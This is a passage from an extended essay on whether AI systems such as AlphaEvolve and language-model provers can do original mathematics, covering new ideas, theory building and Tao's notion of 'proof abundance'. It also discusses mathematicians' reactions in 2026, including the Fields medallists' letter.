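Fast search can also replace invention. In 2025 four mathematicians, two of them at Google DeepMind, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. In most of them, the goal was to find an object that makes some number as large or small as possible.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, explain AlphaEvolve's search using the problem of finding the network of 50 points with the most lines that contains no triangle and no loop of four lines. An ordinary search program starts with a random network and adds or removes one line at a time. AlphaEvolve instead changes a program that draws networks. The best answer, the Hoffman–Singleton graph, has 175 lines and is so symmetrical that a short program can draw it, while many mediocre networks have no short description.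 Searching among programs therefore favours orderly objects, which are often the best ones.

For most of the 67 problems, they had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for better objects. Each program gets a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. One slow call to a language model can then produce millions of quick trials.

AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23 problems, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four researchers, told Quanta Magazine that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. He and his colleagues, who were not experts in many of the areas, needed a day or two for each. If "a few months" means three, the 23 improvements alone would have required nearly six years of expert work. By this estimate, AlphaEvolve lets people do more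 mathematics of a kind they could already do.

Georgiev and colleagues come close to making this objection in their own written assessment. They conclude that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions that were already within reach, where nobody had spent the time to find the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new, deep insight. One of their best examples concerns Kakeya sets in a finite version of four-dimensional space. After trivial changes of variable, AlphaEvolve's construction exactly matched a published one everywhere outside a three-dimensional slice. Nobody had given AlphaEvolve the paper containing that construction, but the paper may have been in its language model's training data, so the match could be due to rediscovery or memorization.

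Another of their experiments suggests that a system's failure to produce an idea is weak evidence that it can't. A *Nikodym set* in a finite plane of *q* by *q* points is a set such that every point of the plane lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out about *q* log *q* points. The team then told it that leaving out about *q*^(3/2) was possible, without saying how, and it eventually found several ways to do so. For *q* = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, this raises the number left out from about 94,000 to about a million. The system had been able to find the better construction without the hint, but had not searched in the right place for long enough.

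OpenAI's October release took the same approach to proofs, trying many problems. Liu reports that its 372 families of results came from about 4,000 attempted problems, a success rate of at most about 9%, since about half the manuscripts were unverified at release.

### Do small steps count?

People who accept this description of the systems can still reject the conclusion, because much human research also recombines known ideas. Gowers said this about combinatorics. Epoch AI says in a footnote that applying known mathematics correctly and precisely may well make up most human mathematical reasoning. If a journal would accept a person's new combination of known techniques as research, it's hard to see why a model's should count for less.

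That is a good reply to anyone who denies that AI systems do research, but it doesn't defend a short timeline, which is a forecast of when AI will match the best human mathematicians. Suppose 95 papers in 100 recombine known ideas and the other five introduce techniques that the next thousand papers will use. A system that could only recombine known ideas would transform the profession but still not match the mathematicians who introduce those techniques.

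Another reply is that enough small steps make a large one. Each result becomes known material for the next step, so a system that keeps its results, as Danus does, can build on them. Suppose a proof needs ten successive steps and the model proposes the right one a tenth of the time. The model needs about 10¹⁰ attempts at the whole proof if a checker can judge only the finished version, but only about 100 attempts at single steps if the checker can identify each right step as it comes.

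A checker such as Lean can confirm that a step is true but not that it helps with the proof. If each of ten stages offers ten true statements and only one is on the way to the theorem, checking them for truth still leaves the system with 10¹⁰ routes. Small steps add up quickly when a program scores progress, as in AlphaEvolve, but few open problems come with such a measure. Tao made a similar point to Quanta Magazine in April 2026, comparing AI systems to jumping robots that can sometimes clear a six-foot wall no person could climb but cannot plan a route up a mountain. The Navier–Stokes proof that September is some evidence that they can now manage longer proofs, though people partly directed the agents.

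### Criteria for a new idea

The disagreement depends partly on what each side counts as a new idea. In *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?*, a personal blog post, Aschieri argues that a creative system has to make new concepts that are general and worthwhile in their own right. Aschieri classes modifying known concepts, however cleverly, as "analytic" intelligence, which the post says current models have in abundance. By this standard, the colouring proof of the chessboard puzzle might not count as a new idea, since chessboards already had colours.

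The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* uses a much lower standard and counts the unit distance disproof as new mathematical knowledge. The disproof certainly is new knowledge, but new knowledge can come from an old idea. For example, adding up a long string of digits that nobody has added up before shows whether their sum is odd or even, which is also new knowledge.

It is more useful to ask where the idea came from. If specialists cannot trace a technique to any earlier source, the system probably did more than recombine. The result of this test depends on how finely they divide the technique. For example, they can trace every ingredient of the unit distance construction, but not the decision to combine them for that problem. The source may also be unpublished. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that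 OpenAI's ten August results included the existence of non-sofic groups, which are infinite groups that finite ones cannot approximate in a certain sense. Liu notes that researchers in the field suggested that key ideas behind the August results may have come from their own unpublished work. Outsiders can't check this without knowing what the model was trained on.

Other mathematicians can show that an idea is valuable by using it on problems it was not made for, whether a person or an AI produced it. They do not need to know how the model works to do this. But an idea that a model finds in a forgotten paper can be just as useful, so reuse does not show that an idea is new.

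Even the people involved can find it hard to say who had an idea. Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues were studying the ways a sphere can sit inside certain spaces called flag varieties. Tools built on Google's Gemini proved a simple case, and the proof was so clear that the mathematicians could see how the general argument should go. They sketched that argument and the AI filled in the details. Vakil asked Quanta Magazine, "Who is that idea due to?" He said at first that he would have found the proof given enough time, and then that he wasn't sure.

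The hypercubes that Williamson and his co-authors found with AlphaEvolve raise the same question. Williamson's notes describe a search for large hypercubes, but according to Quanta Magazine, the team asked for large values of a different quantity, the *d*-invariant, and recognised the hypercubes only when they studied the program AlphaEvolve had written. If Quanta's account is right, the program built the hypercubes and people supplied the concept, and neither contribution would have been much use alone.

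A demanding but fair standard would combine these tests by requiring an AI system to produce, without a mathematical hint from a person, a technique that specialists cannot trace to any earlier source. Other mathematicians would also have to use the technique on different problems. Nothing had clearly met all three conditions by early December 2026. The unit distance construction comes closest to meeting the conditions on hints and reuse, but its ingredients were known. For the Jacobian counterexample and the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, it is unclear or disputed how much of the key idea came from the AI system.

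That record only weakly supports the objection, because most of the results are a few months old and reuse takes time. Few human papers would pass the same test in their first year, so a fair comparison also needs the rate for human papers.

### What the objection still predicts

With the unit distance disproof and the Navier–Stokes theorem, AI systems solved problems that strong specialists had worked on without success. These results refuted a view one could still hold in early 2026, that AI systems solved only open problems no good specialist had seriously tried.

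A narrower claim is still defensible: AI systems can find connections and choices that specialists missed, but not techniques without clear precedents. If that is right, people working through the autumn's proofs will trace each technique either to the literature or to a person. The Riemann proof is the most likely counterexample. If the records of Alpöge's sessions show that Claude proposed the chain of theta lifts unprompted, and number theorists find nothing like it in earlier work, the claim will be very hard to defend.

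Some versions of the objection cannot be tested. Liu describes a group of mathematicians who believe that AI can never leave the "convex hull" of its training data. The convex hull of a set of points contains everything one can reach by averaging them, so the hull of three points is the triangle between them. No one has said how to average two theorems, so nobody can check whether a proof lies inside the hull. If the phrase just means that the parts of a proof existed before, it applies to all mathematics, because every formal proof combines axioms by fixed rules. It would also apply to Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which built on Hamilton's work. If critics answer each new result by listing its known ingredients, no result could refute them unless they say in advance what would count as new.

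One way to test the narrower claim without waiting for AI to settle famous conjectures is to ask for new proofs of old theorems, which specialists can compare with the existing methods. Liu reports that Pharos, another of the agents Liu works on, took 20 hours to find a new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a theorem in algebraic geometry first proved decades ago. GPT-6 Astra alone had failed to find one, even with expert guidance. This result comes from the system's builders, and specialists outside the team would have to judge how much the method differs from earlier ones.

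The other is to train a model only on texts written before a known invention and see whether it produces the invention on its own. A model trained on nothing written after 1968 could try to prove the theorem for which Stepanov devised his method in 1969. If it found a comparable method, it could not have memorized the answer. But far less mathematics existed in 1968, so a failure might only mean that the model had too little to learn from. A later cutoff would leave more text, but fewer inventions whose importance mathematicians have had time to judge.

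## Theory building, choosing questions and learning new concepts

The famous problems that AI systems helped to settle in 2026 were all precise statements before any system worked on them. Erdős had posed the unit distance problem, Keller the Jacobian conjecture and Riemann his hypothesis, and earlier mathematicians had built the concepts those statements use. Much of the remaining case against a short timeline rests on this, because many mathematicians think the deepest non-routine work is making concepts and finding questions rather than proving stated conjectures. Someone who holds this view can accept that every proof of 2026 is correct, and even non-routine, and still doubt that AI will match the best mathematicians by 2030.

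### Problem solvers and theory builders

Mathematicians disagreed about which part of their work matters most long before AI could do any of it. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*, an essay from around 2000, Gowers distinguishes problem solvers, who see solving problems as their central aim, from theory builders, who care more about building and understanding theories. Readers who are unsure where they belong can ask whether they agree more that the point of solving problems is to understand mathematics better, or that the point of understanding mathematics is to become better at solving problems. Most mathematicians see some truth in both statements but prefer one.

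Gowers's typical problem solver is Erdős. His typical theory builder is the geometer Michael Atiyah, who said in a 1984 interview that he had never started with a particular goal, "except the goal of understanding mathematics". All mathematicians do some of both kinds of work, but they differ in which they prioritize. Nearly all the evidence about AI concerns work in Erdős's style. A company can give a model a list of open problems and count the solutions, but it can't test Atiyah's way of working like this because he didn't start with particular problems to solve.

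Gowers wrote the essay to defend combinatorics, a problem solvers' subject, against the complaint that it is just a collection of unrelated results. He replies that it does have a theory, made of general principles that are often too vague to state as theorems. Mathematicians learn these principles from particular proofs, such as one by Erdős about colouring.

Suppose a line joins every two of 100 points, and we want to colour each line red or blue so that no ten points have all the lines among them the same colour. Such a colouring is hard to design, but Erdős's method proves that one exists by tossing a coin to colour each line. Ten points have 45 lines among them, so the chance that all 45 match is 2/2⁴⁵, or about 1 in 17.6 trillion. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten points from 100, so a random colouring has, on average, about 0.98 groups of ten with matching lines. Since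 the average is below one, at least one colouring has no such group.

According to Gowers, this proof is famous for the general principle mathematicians learned from it, rather than for its difficulty or its applications. The principle is that when a problem seems to require an evenly spread object, a random one will often do. Some problems that had looked impossible become almost trivial to mathematicians who know this. A short answer to one question thus enlarged the theory of the whole subject, so it is hard to separate solving problems sharply from building theory.

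### Kitcher's five parts

The philosopher Philip Kitcher divided a mathematical practice into five parts, which help to state the objection precisely. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) lists them as L, S, R, Q and M. The last column applies them to the domino puzzle.

| Part | What it contains | In the domino puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| L | language and concepts | "domino", "square" and, later, the colour of a square |
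| S | accepted statements | dominoes can't cover the board without its two corners |
| R | accepted forms of reasoning | counting the squares of each colour |
| Q | questions that mathematicians consider important | which boards can dominoes cover? |
| M | standards and aims | whether a computer's search is a satisfying proof |

For Kitcher, mathematics progresses when the whole practice changes, not only when S grows. Hadari and Koberda, two mathematicians writing five days after the announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, conclude that much of AI's visible output has enlarged S "without comparably visible changes to L, Q, or M". They repeat the question "Where are the conjectures?", a criticism of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts.

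Hadari and Koberda leave R off their list of unchanged parts, and it has changed a little. Mathematicians already reuse the unit distance construction, for example in the disproof of the sum-product conjecture. One could also argue that M has changed, since many mathematicians accepted the Riemann theorem on a computer's certificate before anyone could explain the proof. But it was people who made that change, in response to AI. People also decide what to ask next, though AI results affect Q by closing some questions and making others more urgent. Yang-Hui He writes that since the Jacobian counterexample in three variables, every mathematician he knows has been fixated on the two-variable case. Hadari and Koberda's observation is best read as the narrower claim that AI systems have rarely supplied the new concept or question themselves.

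Conjectures are missing partly because the companies mostly asked for proofs. For the October release, OpenAI's system worked through a list of open problems, a task that returns solutions or failures. The release is therefore only weak evidence that the system cannot make good conjectures, but it does not support the view that it can. The trajectory argument extrapolates from a record of measured improvement, and there is hardly any such record for forming concepts or choosing questions.

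### Before there is a problem to solve

In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’*, the mathematician David Manderscheid gives an example of a question that somebody had to invent. MRI patients used to have to lie still in a metal tube for half an hour or more. In the mid-2000s researchers developed *compressed sensing*, which reconstructs an image from far fewer samples than people had thought necessary.

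The idea also works on a very small signal, such as one made of eight unknown numbers, where each measurement gives one equation about them. In general, we need eight equations to find eight unknowns, but two are enough if we know that seven of the numbers are zero, even if we don't know which seven. We measure the plain sum, and then a weighted sum in which the first number counts once, the second twice, the third three times and so on. If the results are 5 and 15, the nonzero number is 5, and it is in third place because 15/5 = 3.

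Everyone knew the answer was eight, so in the old terms there was no open problem. Somebody first had to ask how many measurements a signal needs when most of its numbers are zero. Such signals are called *sparse*, and most images are close to sparse when described in a suitable way.

If up to *k* of the numbers are nonzero, 2*k* weighted sums with higher and higher powers as weights always determine them. For an image, however, the weights become so large that a tiny error in one measurement ruins the answer. The problem became precise and useful only when it also required a method that tolerates errors and runs quickly on a computer.

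One solution is to take random measurements and then pick, from all the signals that fit them, the one whose entries have the smallest total size. For a signal of *n* numbers, of which *k* matter, this needs *k* log(*n*/*k*) measurements, up to a constant factor. If 10,000 numbers out of a million matter, the formula gives about 46,000.

Manderscheid believes that current AI models could not have formulated the right question, though they might have helped people do the work faster. This is hard to check now because any current model has been trained on text about compressed sensing.

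Pure mathematics has similar cases. Bessis, who left mathematical research to found a machine-learning company, describes one from his own work in *The fall of the theorem economy*. The theorem he ranks as his second best has a proof of a few pages. As soon as he thought of it, he knew that it was true and would be easy to prove, and writing down the exact statement was easy too. The hard part was suspecting that something like it should exist and finding definitions that made it easy to express. Another definition in the same preprint became the key ingredient in his proof of a well-known conjecture, and that proof made his reputation.

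If First Proof had used Bessis's theorem as a problem, the question would have had to include his definitions. A system could then have earned full marks without doing any of the work he found difficult.

### Klainerman's argument

At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics within a few years, including at proposing new conjectures and insightful definitions. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) calls this prediction irresponsible. Klainerman, who works on the equations of black holes, accepts that many of the AI proofs are correct. But he thinks forecasts like Tsimerman's rest on the mistaken idea that proving theorems is the main purpose of mathematics.

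One of his examples is the equation of degree five. The quadratic formula solves every quadratic equation with arithmetic and a square root. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula using arithmetic and roots of any degree solves every equation of degree five. Évariste Galois then attached a *group* to each equation, the set of rearrangements of its solutions that preserve every algebraic relation among them. The structure of the group determines whether arithmetic and roots can solve the equation, which explains why they can solve *x*⁵ − 2 = 0 but not *x*⁵ − *x* − 1 = 0.

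In Kitcher's terms, Abel mainly added a statement to the set that mathematicians accept (S), while Galois also changed their language (L) and the questions they ask (Q). Klainerman says that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, whereas groups became fundamental throughout mathematics and science. A system could be as good as Abel at settling a stated question and still be unable to introduce new concepts and questions as Galois did.

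A new theory may not settle a new question at first. When Descartes described points by coordinates, he turned problems about lines and circles into problems about equations. This helped lead to calculus and gave physicists a mathematical language, though at first glance it only gave new proofs of old theorems. His work would have scored low on a benchmark that counted newly solved problems.

Klainerman also rejects Tsimerman's description of mathematics as a closed system. He argues that it looks closed only to someone who thinks its purpose is to settle famous problems in established fields. Those problems suit AI because people have already formulated the questions, developed the concepts and written down many methods. New fields often start from questions in other sciences, especially physics.

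He makes a similar point about the choice of question in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes theorem. He thinks the solutions it constructs are highly unphysical and probably so unstable that a slight disturbance would destroy them, though he notes that nobody has established the instability. He would rather know whether fluids stay smooth from all starting conditions outside some exceptional set. Somebody has to define "exceptional" well to make that question precise, and a system told to solve the prize problem doesn't need such a definition.

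His other arguments concern how AI systems learn. Training improves a model's performance on an objective people supply, such as predicting the next token. "What is the loss function for discovering algebra, calculus, evolution", he asks, along with several other great theories. Nobody has an answer, so companies can't train a model directly to invent calculus. But training for one objective often produces other abilities. Natural selection didn't reward our ancestors for doing calculus, yet humans invented it, and predicting text doesn't look like a way to learn to settle an 80-year-old conjecture.

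Klainerman adds that language models learn from finished texts, which leave out the thinking that first led to a concept. This objection applies better to early language models than to reasoning models, which also learn from their own attempts. OpenAI's published record of its unit distance run contains plenty of exploration that a finished paper would leave out.

His examples are good evidence that the AI results announced so far don't establish an ability to build theories. His doubts about the future depend more on his view that human creativity draws on taste, intuition and bodily experience, which he thinks algorithms probably can't reproduce. A list of proved theorems can't settle that philosophical question.

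### Concepts newer than the training data

Litt, who defended much of the trajectory argument in February 2026, found little theory building in the AI answers to First Proof. In a passage that Bessis quotes, he says that human authors often develop useful new objects and terminology as they write a proof, while "the models usually just plow ahead".

Litt also pointed out that models are weak on concepts newer than their training data. This may be because engineers train a network and then freeze it, so that users are questioning what Yang-Hui He calls "a rigid object". A mathematician gradually gets used to a new definition by trying examples and making mistakes, and a month later she still has what she learned. A frozen model can read the definition in its prompt, but it hasn't been trained on thousands of pages that use the new term, as it has for a word like "prime". It also keeps nothing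 after the session unless a scaffold saves its notes.

This weakness would harm theory building more than proving, because any concept a model invents is newer than its training data. The model might write down a promising definition and then work with it badly.

Models can use some new material. OpenAI's agents worked on Navier–Stokes with the help of a days-old proof about the Euler equations. This is good evidence that models can build on a new result, but weaker evidence that they can learn new concepts, because the proof concerned equations that mathematicians have studied for centuries.

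Companies also replace their models often, so a concept published in spring may be in a new model's training data by autumn. That would help with a single new definition, but a theory usually has several layers of definitions, each built on the one before. If every layer had to wait six months for a new model, five layers would take two and a half years.

A direct test would use definitions published after a model's training ended, and pair each problem about a new concept with a problem of similar difficulty about an old one. If the gap between scores on the two kinds of problem shrank from one model to the next, the weakness with new concepts would probably be temporary.

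### From small concepts to new fields

The main reply to this is that hard proofs involve theory building on a small scale. Bessis quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but thinks nobody can find the right ones by pure thought, so mathematicians have to find problems that can't be solved without a new concept. If Scholze is right, a system that keeps solving harder problems will eventually have to create concepts. Bessis's own definition, which settled a conjecture, fits this account. The chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof may also fit, if Claude rather than Alpöge came up with it.

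Yang-Hui He calls himself more neutral than some of his colleagues, who believe that AI can never be creative enough to start a new field. Solving open problems already takes creativity and ingenuity, he argues, and he sees no reason why new fields should not grow out of such steps. Hadari and Koberda agree that nothing requires AI to stop at producing knowledge. They expect people to keep a distinct role in the near and middle term, and deliberately make no predictions beyond that.

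This reply doesn't adequately explain how to recognize which new concepts are important. A proof may need a dozen small definitions, most of which will never be useful again. To start a field, somebody has to notice the one that matters elsewhere, as mathematicians did with Erdős's coin tosses. A system gets no practice at this by solving the next problem on a list.

Hadari and Koberda's historical examples show how rare such judgement is. The Langlands program, a network of conjectured links between number theory and other fields, began with a 17-page handwritten letter and has led to thousands of pages of mathematics and several Fields Medals. David Kazhdan's "property (T)" looks at first like an obscure condition on groups, and his original paper did not fully explain its power. But these cases also weaken the objection. An observer a few months after Kazhdan's paper might have seen no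 change in L or Q, and most of the major AI results are also only a few months old.

Bessis's experience suggests that wide knowledge could produce concepts as well as proofs. Soon after he invented the definition he is proudest of, he discovered that it was essentially equivalent to a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. He thinks a good language model might have noticed the similarity and reached the result before him. He calls the unused value of such unnoticed connections the "Overhang" and expects it to be gigantic. If many important concepts have an unnoticed equivalent in another field, AI systems could add to L by shallow generalisation, without a separate talent for invention.

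Even so, Bessis sees a real possibility that AI will dominate problem solving long before it becomes adequate at building concepts. In his spring 2026 essay, he imagined an AI company producing a two-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis a year later. He didn't expect exactly that, but Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of 17 million lines in November. He also wrote that in such a case people would still have supplied the conjecture and every concept in it, and that remains true.

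### Testing conjectures and theories

Bessis thinks mathematicians can't build a benchmark for understanding and concept building because the value of that work is too intangible. There is, however, a proposed standard for conjectures, the *Birch Test*. It is named after Bryan Birch, who in the early 1960s worked with Peter Swinnerton-Dyer in Cambridge, using a computer to plot data about elliptic curves, a kind of cubic equation. The pattern they found became one of the Millennium problems.

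A discovery passes the Birch Test if an AI system produces it automatically, people can state it as a definite conjecture, and it is hard and interesting enough for mathematicians to work on. Yang-Hui He (2025), in *Mathematics*, sets a very strict standard for "automatically", under which people may not choose the data, the literature or the algorithm.

In his 2026 lecture notes, Yang-Hui He writes that no major conjecture raised by AI has passed the test, although a few came close. Google DeepMind's researchers used a neural network to find a new relation between quantities that describe knots, but he doesn't consider it hard enough because they could prove it themselves. A discovery about singularities in fluids, in his view, needed too much guidance from experts.

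He took part in another discovery that nearly passed the test, on elliptic curves. Each curve has a number for each prime, which records how many solutions the curve has in a simplified arithmetic. He and three colleagues averaged these numbers over many curves and found that the averages rise and fall in a pattern that looks like a flock of starlings. Number theorists are still working on these "murmurations". The discovery fails the test only because he and his colleagues intervened along the way.

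Computers can easily produce conjectures. Programs have done so in combinatorics since the late 1980s, and one called the Ramanujan Machine finds formulas for famous constants. It is harder to pick out the few conjectures that deserve a mathematician's time. Under the Birch Test, mathematicians make that decision, so a verdict can take years.

If the knot relation fails the test because its discoverers could prove it, then a system that made an excellent conjecture and proved it the same day would also fail. This will happen more often as AI gets better at proving theorems. It would be fairer to judge a conjecture by how much other mathematics comes to use it.

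Tests that give results sooner measure smaller steps. In the 2026 experiment, an agent read one published paper and then wrote a conjecture. This tests whether a system can see what might come next, which is useful but far from starting a field. In METR's November tests, models failed to design useful tests for AI systems. That task is closer to choosing a research direction, although it was not about mathematics.

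Hadari and Koberda propose a much more ambitious experiment, which they have not run. They imagine a thousand isolated communities of AI agents with different training data, goals, rules of reasoning and standards of proof. Each community might have to explain why the same phenomenon occurs, and develop whatever concepts it needs. A separate system would then compare the results. Hadari and Koberda would also record failures, including refuted conjectures and cases where a community's existing concepts were inadequate.

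They want to learn which mathematical concepts almost any community would reach and which are accidents of human history. The same experiment could test theory building. If AI communities that had never met the concept of a group invented it, or something equally useful, that would show that AI can enlarge L. But somebody would first have to remove every trace of it from the models' training data. The comparison would also be difficult, because a system that had learned its standards from human mathematics might not recognise a useful concept that no person had thought of.

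## Whether a proof that nobody understands completes the research

A proof that contains an excellent new concept can still be of little use if nobody can find the concept. The Riemann hypothesis was in roughly this position in early December 2026. Lean's developers had certified the proof, but no person fully understood it. Some mathematicians would say that Alpöge and Claude have solved the problem, while others would say that most of the research remains, because the aim was to learn why the zeros lie where they do.

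### Thurston's question

William Thurston, whose ideas helped lead to the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, made the classic case for putting understanding first in a 1994 essay, *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. Collas (2026) points out in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* that Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than how they prove theorems. In a passage that Tao quotes, Thurston says mathematicians should measure their success by whether their work helps people think more clearly about mathematics, not by an "abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

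In the chessboard puzzle, Stickel's search and the colouring argument prove the same fact about the 8 by 8 board, but only the colouring argument gives people an idea they can use elsewhere.

Computers made this a practical issue in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Their proof left more than a thousand cases for a computer to check, and it caused a long controversy. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with whether the theorem was true. In his view, people already believed it but still wanted a proof they could understand.

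Thurston's essay also describes how he once proved theorems faster than a field could absorb them. Early in his career he worked on *foliations*, which divide a space into layers like the pages of a book. Within a few years he settled so many of the main questions that other mathematicians left the field, and some advised students to stay away because they thought he was using up the open problems. Thurston believed that plenty of interesting questions remained, but his papers gave readers little of the thinking behind the results. When he later proved a major theorem about three-dimensional shapes, he put much more effort into teaching others how he thought, and that field grew.

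This is one case, told by the person at the centre of it. It is still useful because a human wrote every proof and all of them were correct. The harm came from the speed and the lack of explanation.

### Tao's sequence of goals

Tao's August essay develops Thurston's point by trying to state what mathematicians want from problem solving. He starts with the obvious goal of solving as many open problems as possible, then looks for ways to meet it that nobody would welcome. The first is to produce false proofs. Any mathematician with a public email address already receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis.

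So he adds that somebody must verify the solutions. Proof assistants and AI have made verification much faster, but nobody may be able to explain a verified proof, not even the people who prompted the system. In August Tao called this a very real possibility for a major result, and it happened three months later.

His next version therefore requires clear communication. Tao finds that AI systems write with nearly perfect spelling and grammar but dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones. They also tend to omit the overview a reader needs to decide whether the argument is worth the time. He expects this to improve, but he warns that a proof can also be too smooth. His essay reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, covered in frustrated notes Tao made when he was much younger. Struggling through such papers taught him how Bourgain thought, and he eventually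 looked forward to reading them.

Even a readable proof may go unread. Tao's fourth version adds that other mathematicians must digest the result (understand it well enough to use it in their own work) and accept it as a contribution. Authors can help by describing their insights and false starts, and software could save referees time by flagging papers with missing citations or incoherent arguments. But other mathematicians decide whether to accept a result, so Tao concludes that authors and their tools can't optimise acceptance alone.

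The last addition is that the result must enter the definitive theory of its field. By then it should have "its right proof rather than its first proof". Galois gave Abel's theorem such a proof. Tao considers this slow stage, which depends on broad agreement, the most valuable.

Tao's conclusion about the last two stages is partly true by definition. Neither a machine nor a human author can accept a theorem on behalf of number theorists. A person who proves a theorem alone has done research even before the field has absorbed it. By the same standard, AI's need for other people to accept its proofs doesn't show that it lacks any ability.

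Tao thinks authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain "should be viewed as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". By this standard, the Riemann proof was incomplete in early December, since Alpöge had said he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

### From scarce proofs to abundant ones

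Mathematicians built their journals, prizes and hiring rules for a world in which proofs were scarce and a solved problem could serve as a rough measure of everything else they valued. Tao cites Goodhart's law to explain why AI may make that measure less reliable: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." He argues that AI is especially likely to have this effect because generative models are unusually good at producing output that looks right but lacks the quality the measure is meant to track, and because AI companies have a financial interest in results they can quote.

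He calls the new situation *proof abundance*. He expects that proofs will arrive faster than people can check them, that verified proofs will outnumber readable ones, that volunteer referees won't keep up, and that even the published proofs will be too many to work into textbooks.

Better AI provers can't fix the backlog of proofs that nobody has understood. Suppose, for illustration, that the mathematicians in a field have time to understand 100 new proofs a year and write 90. If AI systems add 500 more a year, the backlog grows by 490 a year, and a stronger prover makes it grow faster. If AI explanations let people understand each proof in a fifth of the time, they can get through 500 a year and the backlog grows by only 90.

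First Proof used two or three expert referees for each answer. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would need between 1,444 and 2,166 referee reports.

A backlog of unread proofs does no harm if they aren't worth reading, and mathematicians already ignore many published papers. But somebody has to find the few proofs that matter. Readers of human papers can use the author's reputation and the effort that went into the paper as a rough guide. Neither helps much when one system produces hundreds of papers in a few weeks.

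### The Fields medallists' letter

In June 2026 mathematicians published the Leiden Declaration, which makes 23 recommendations on matters such as disclosing the use of AI and crediting earlier ideas. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it. In *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics*, a news item from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, Peter Scholze welcomed the declaration, saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

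On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) published a sharper letter in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Scholze, James Maynard, Martin Hairer and 21 other Fields Medal winners signed it with him. According to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*, the signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who won in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won in 2026.

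The 25 signatories accept that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields. They object that companies use famous problems as benchmarks, while for mathematicians "solving problems is only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A solution used to be a sure sign of new insights, which people then simplified over years of talks and discussions. Supervisors also give students problems mainly to develop their skills. The signatories fear that mass production of "true/false" statements could destroy fertile ground, and they object to rushed announcements that neither isolate the new ideas nor cite the work behind them. One signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, compares AI proofs to being airdropped on the summit of Everest instead of climbing it, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

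Thurston's experience with foliations is a good precedent for the fear about fertile ground. The unit distance disproof is evidence against that fear, because within about a week it had inspired four mathematicians to disprove the sum-product conjecture. The unit distance disproof had a short central idea, and experts had explained it clearly by then.

No AI company seems to have published a formal reply to the letter. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech that week, after researchers there criticised it. In the same month an independent group of mathematicians, including Hairer and Gowers, began advising OpenAI on how to release results from an unreleased model. In October OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts at once, many of them unchecked, but it then held back its Yang–Mills proof until a committee was satisfied with it.

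Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, did answer the objections, apparently speaking for himself. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published on Proofs and Prompts, a blog for mathematicians, he predicts that they "will not age well". He argues that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as a proof, and that they routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. He also calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", because it is worth knowing what is true even when we can't see why.

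The other response is from Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. He agrees that mathematics is about understanding, but points out that universities have spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they publish. He writes that it would be strange to build such a system and then blame machines for producing papers efficiently. Doğan thinks the letter, which more than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September, was a wasted chance to propose changes to those rewards.

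### Gowers's reason for not signing

In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) starts with a story that supports the letter. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that, for positive whole numbers, two cubes can't add up to a cube, and likewise for higher powers. He looked at the differences between successive cubes, hoping to see why none of them was itself a cube. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. Taking differences again gives 12, 18 and 24, and once more gives 6 and 6. He discovered that repeatedly taking differences of successive *n*th powers always leads to a constant sequence, whose value is *n*! = 1 × 2 × … × *n*.

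He made no progress on Fermat's Last Theorem this way, but when a teacher later covered difference sequences, he understood them far better than he would have otherwise. If a machine had given him the proof, it would have answered his question without giving him that understanding.

Gowers still refused to say that understanding is the primary goal of mathematics. He is a problem solver, in the terms of his earlier essay, and he worries that the letter treats that temperament as a mistake.

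In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford says he wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but not to keep problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working. He shares other mathematicians' fears for their jobs, but thinks many recent statements confuse those fears with the purpose of research.

### Values and abilities

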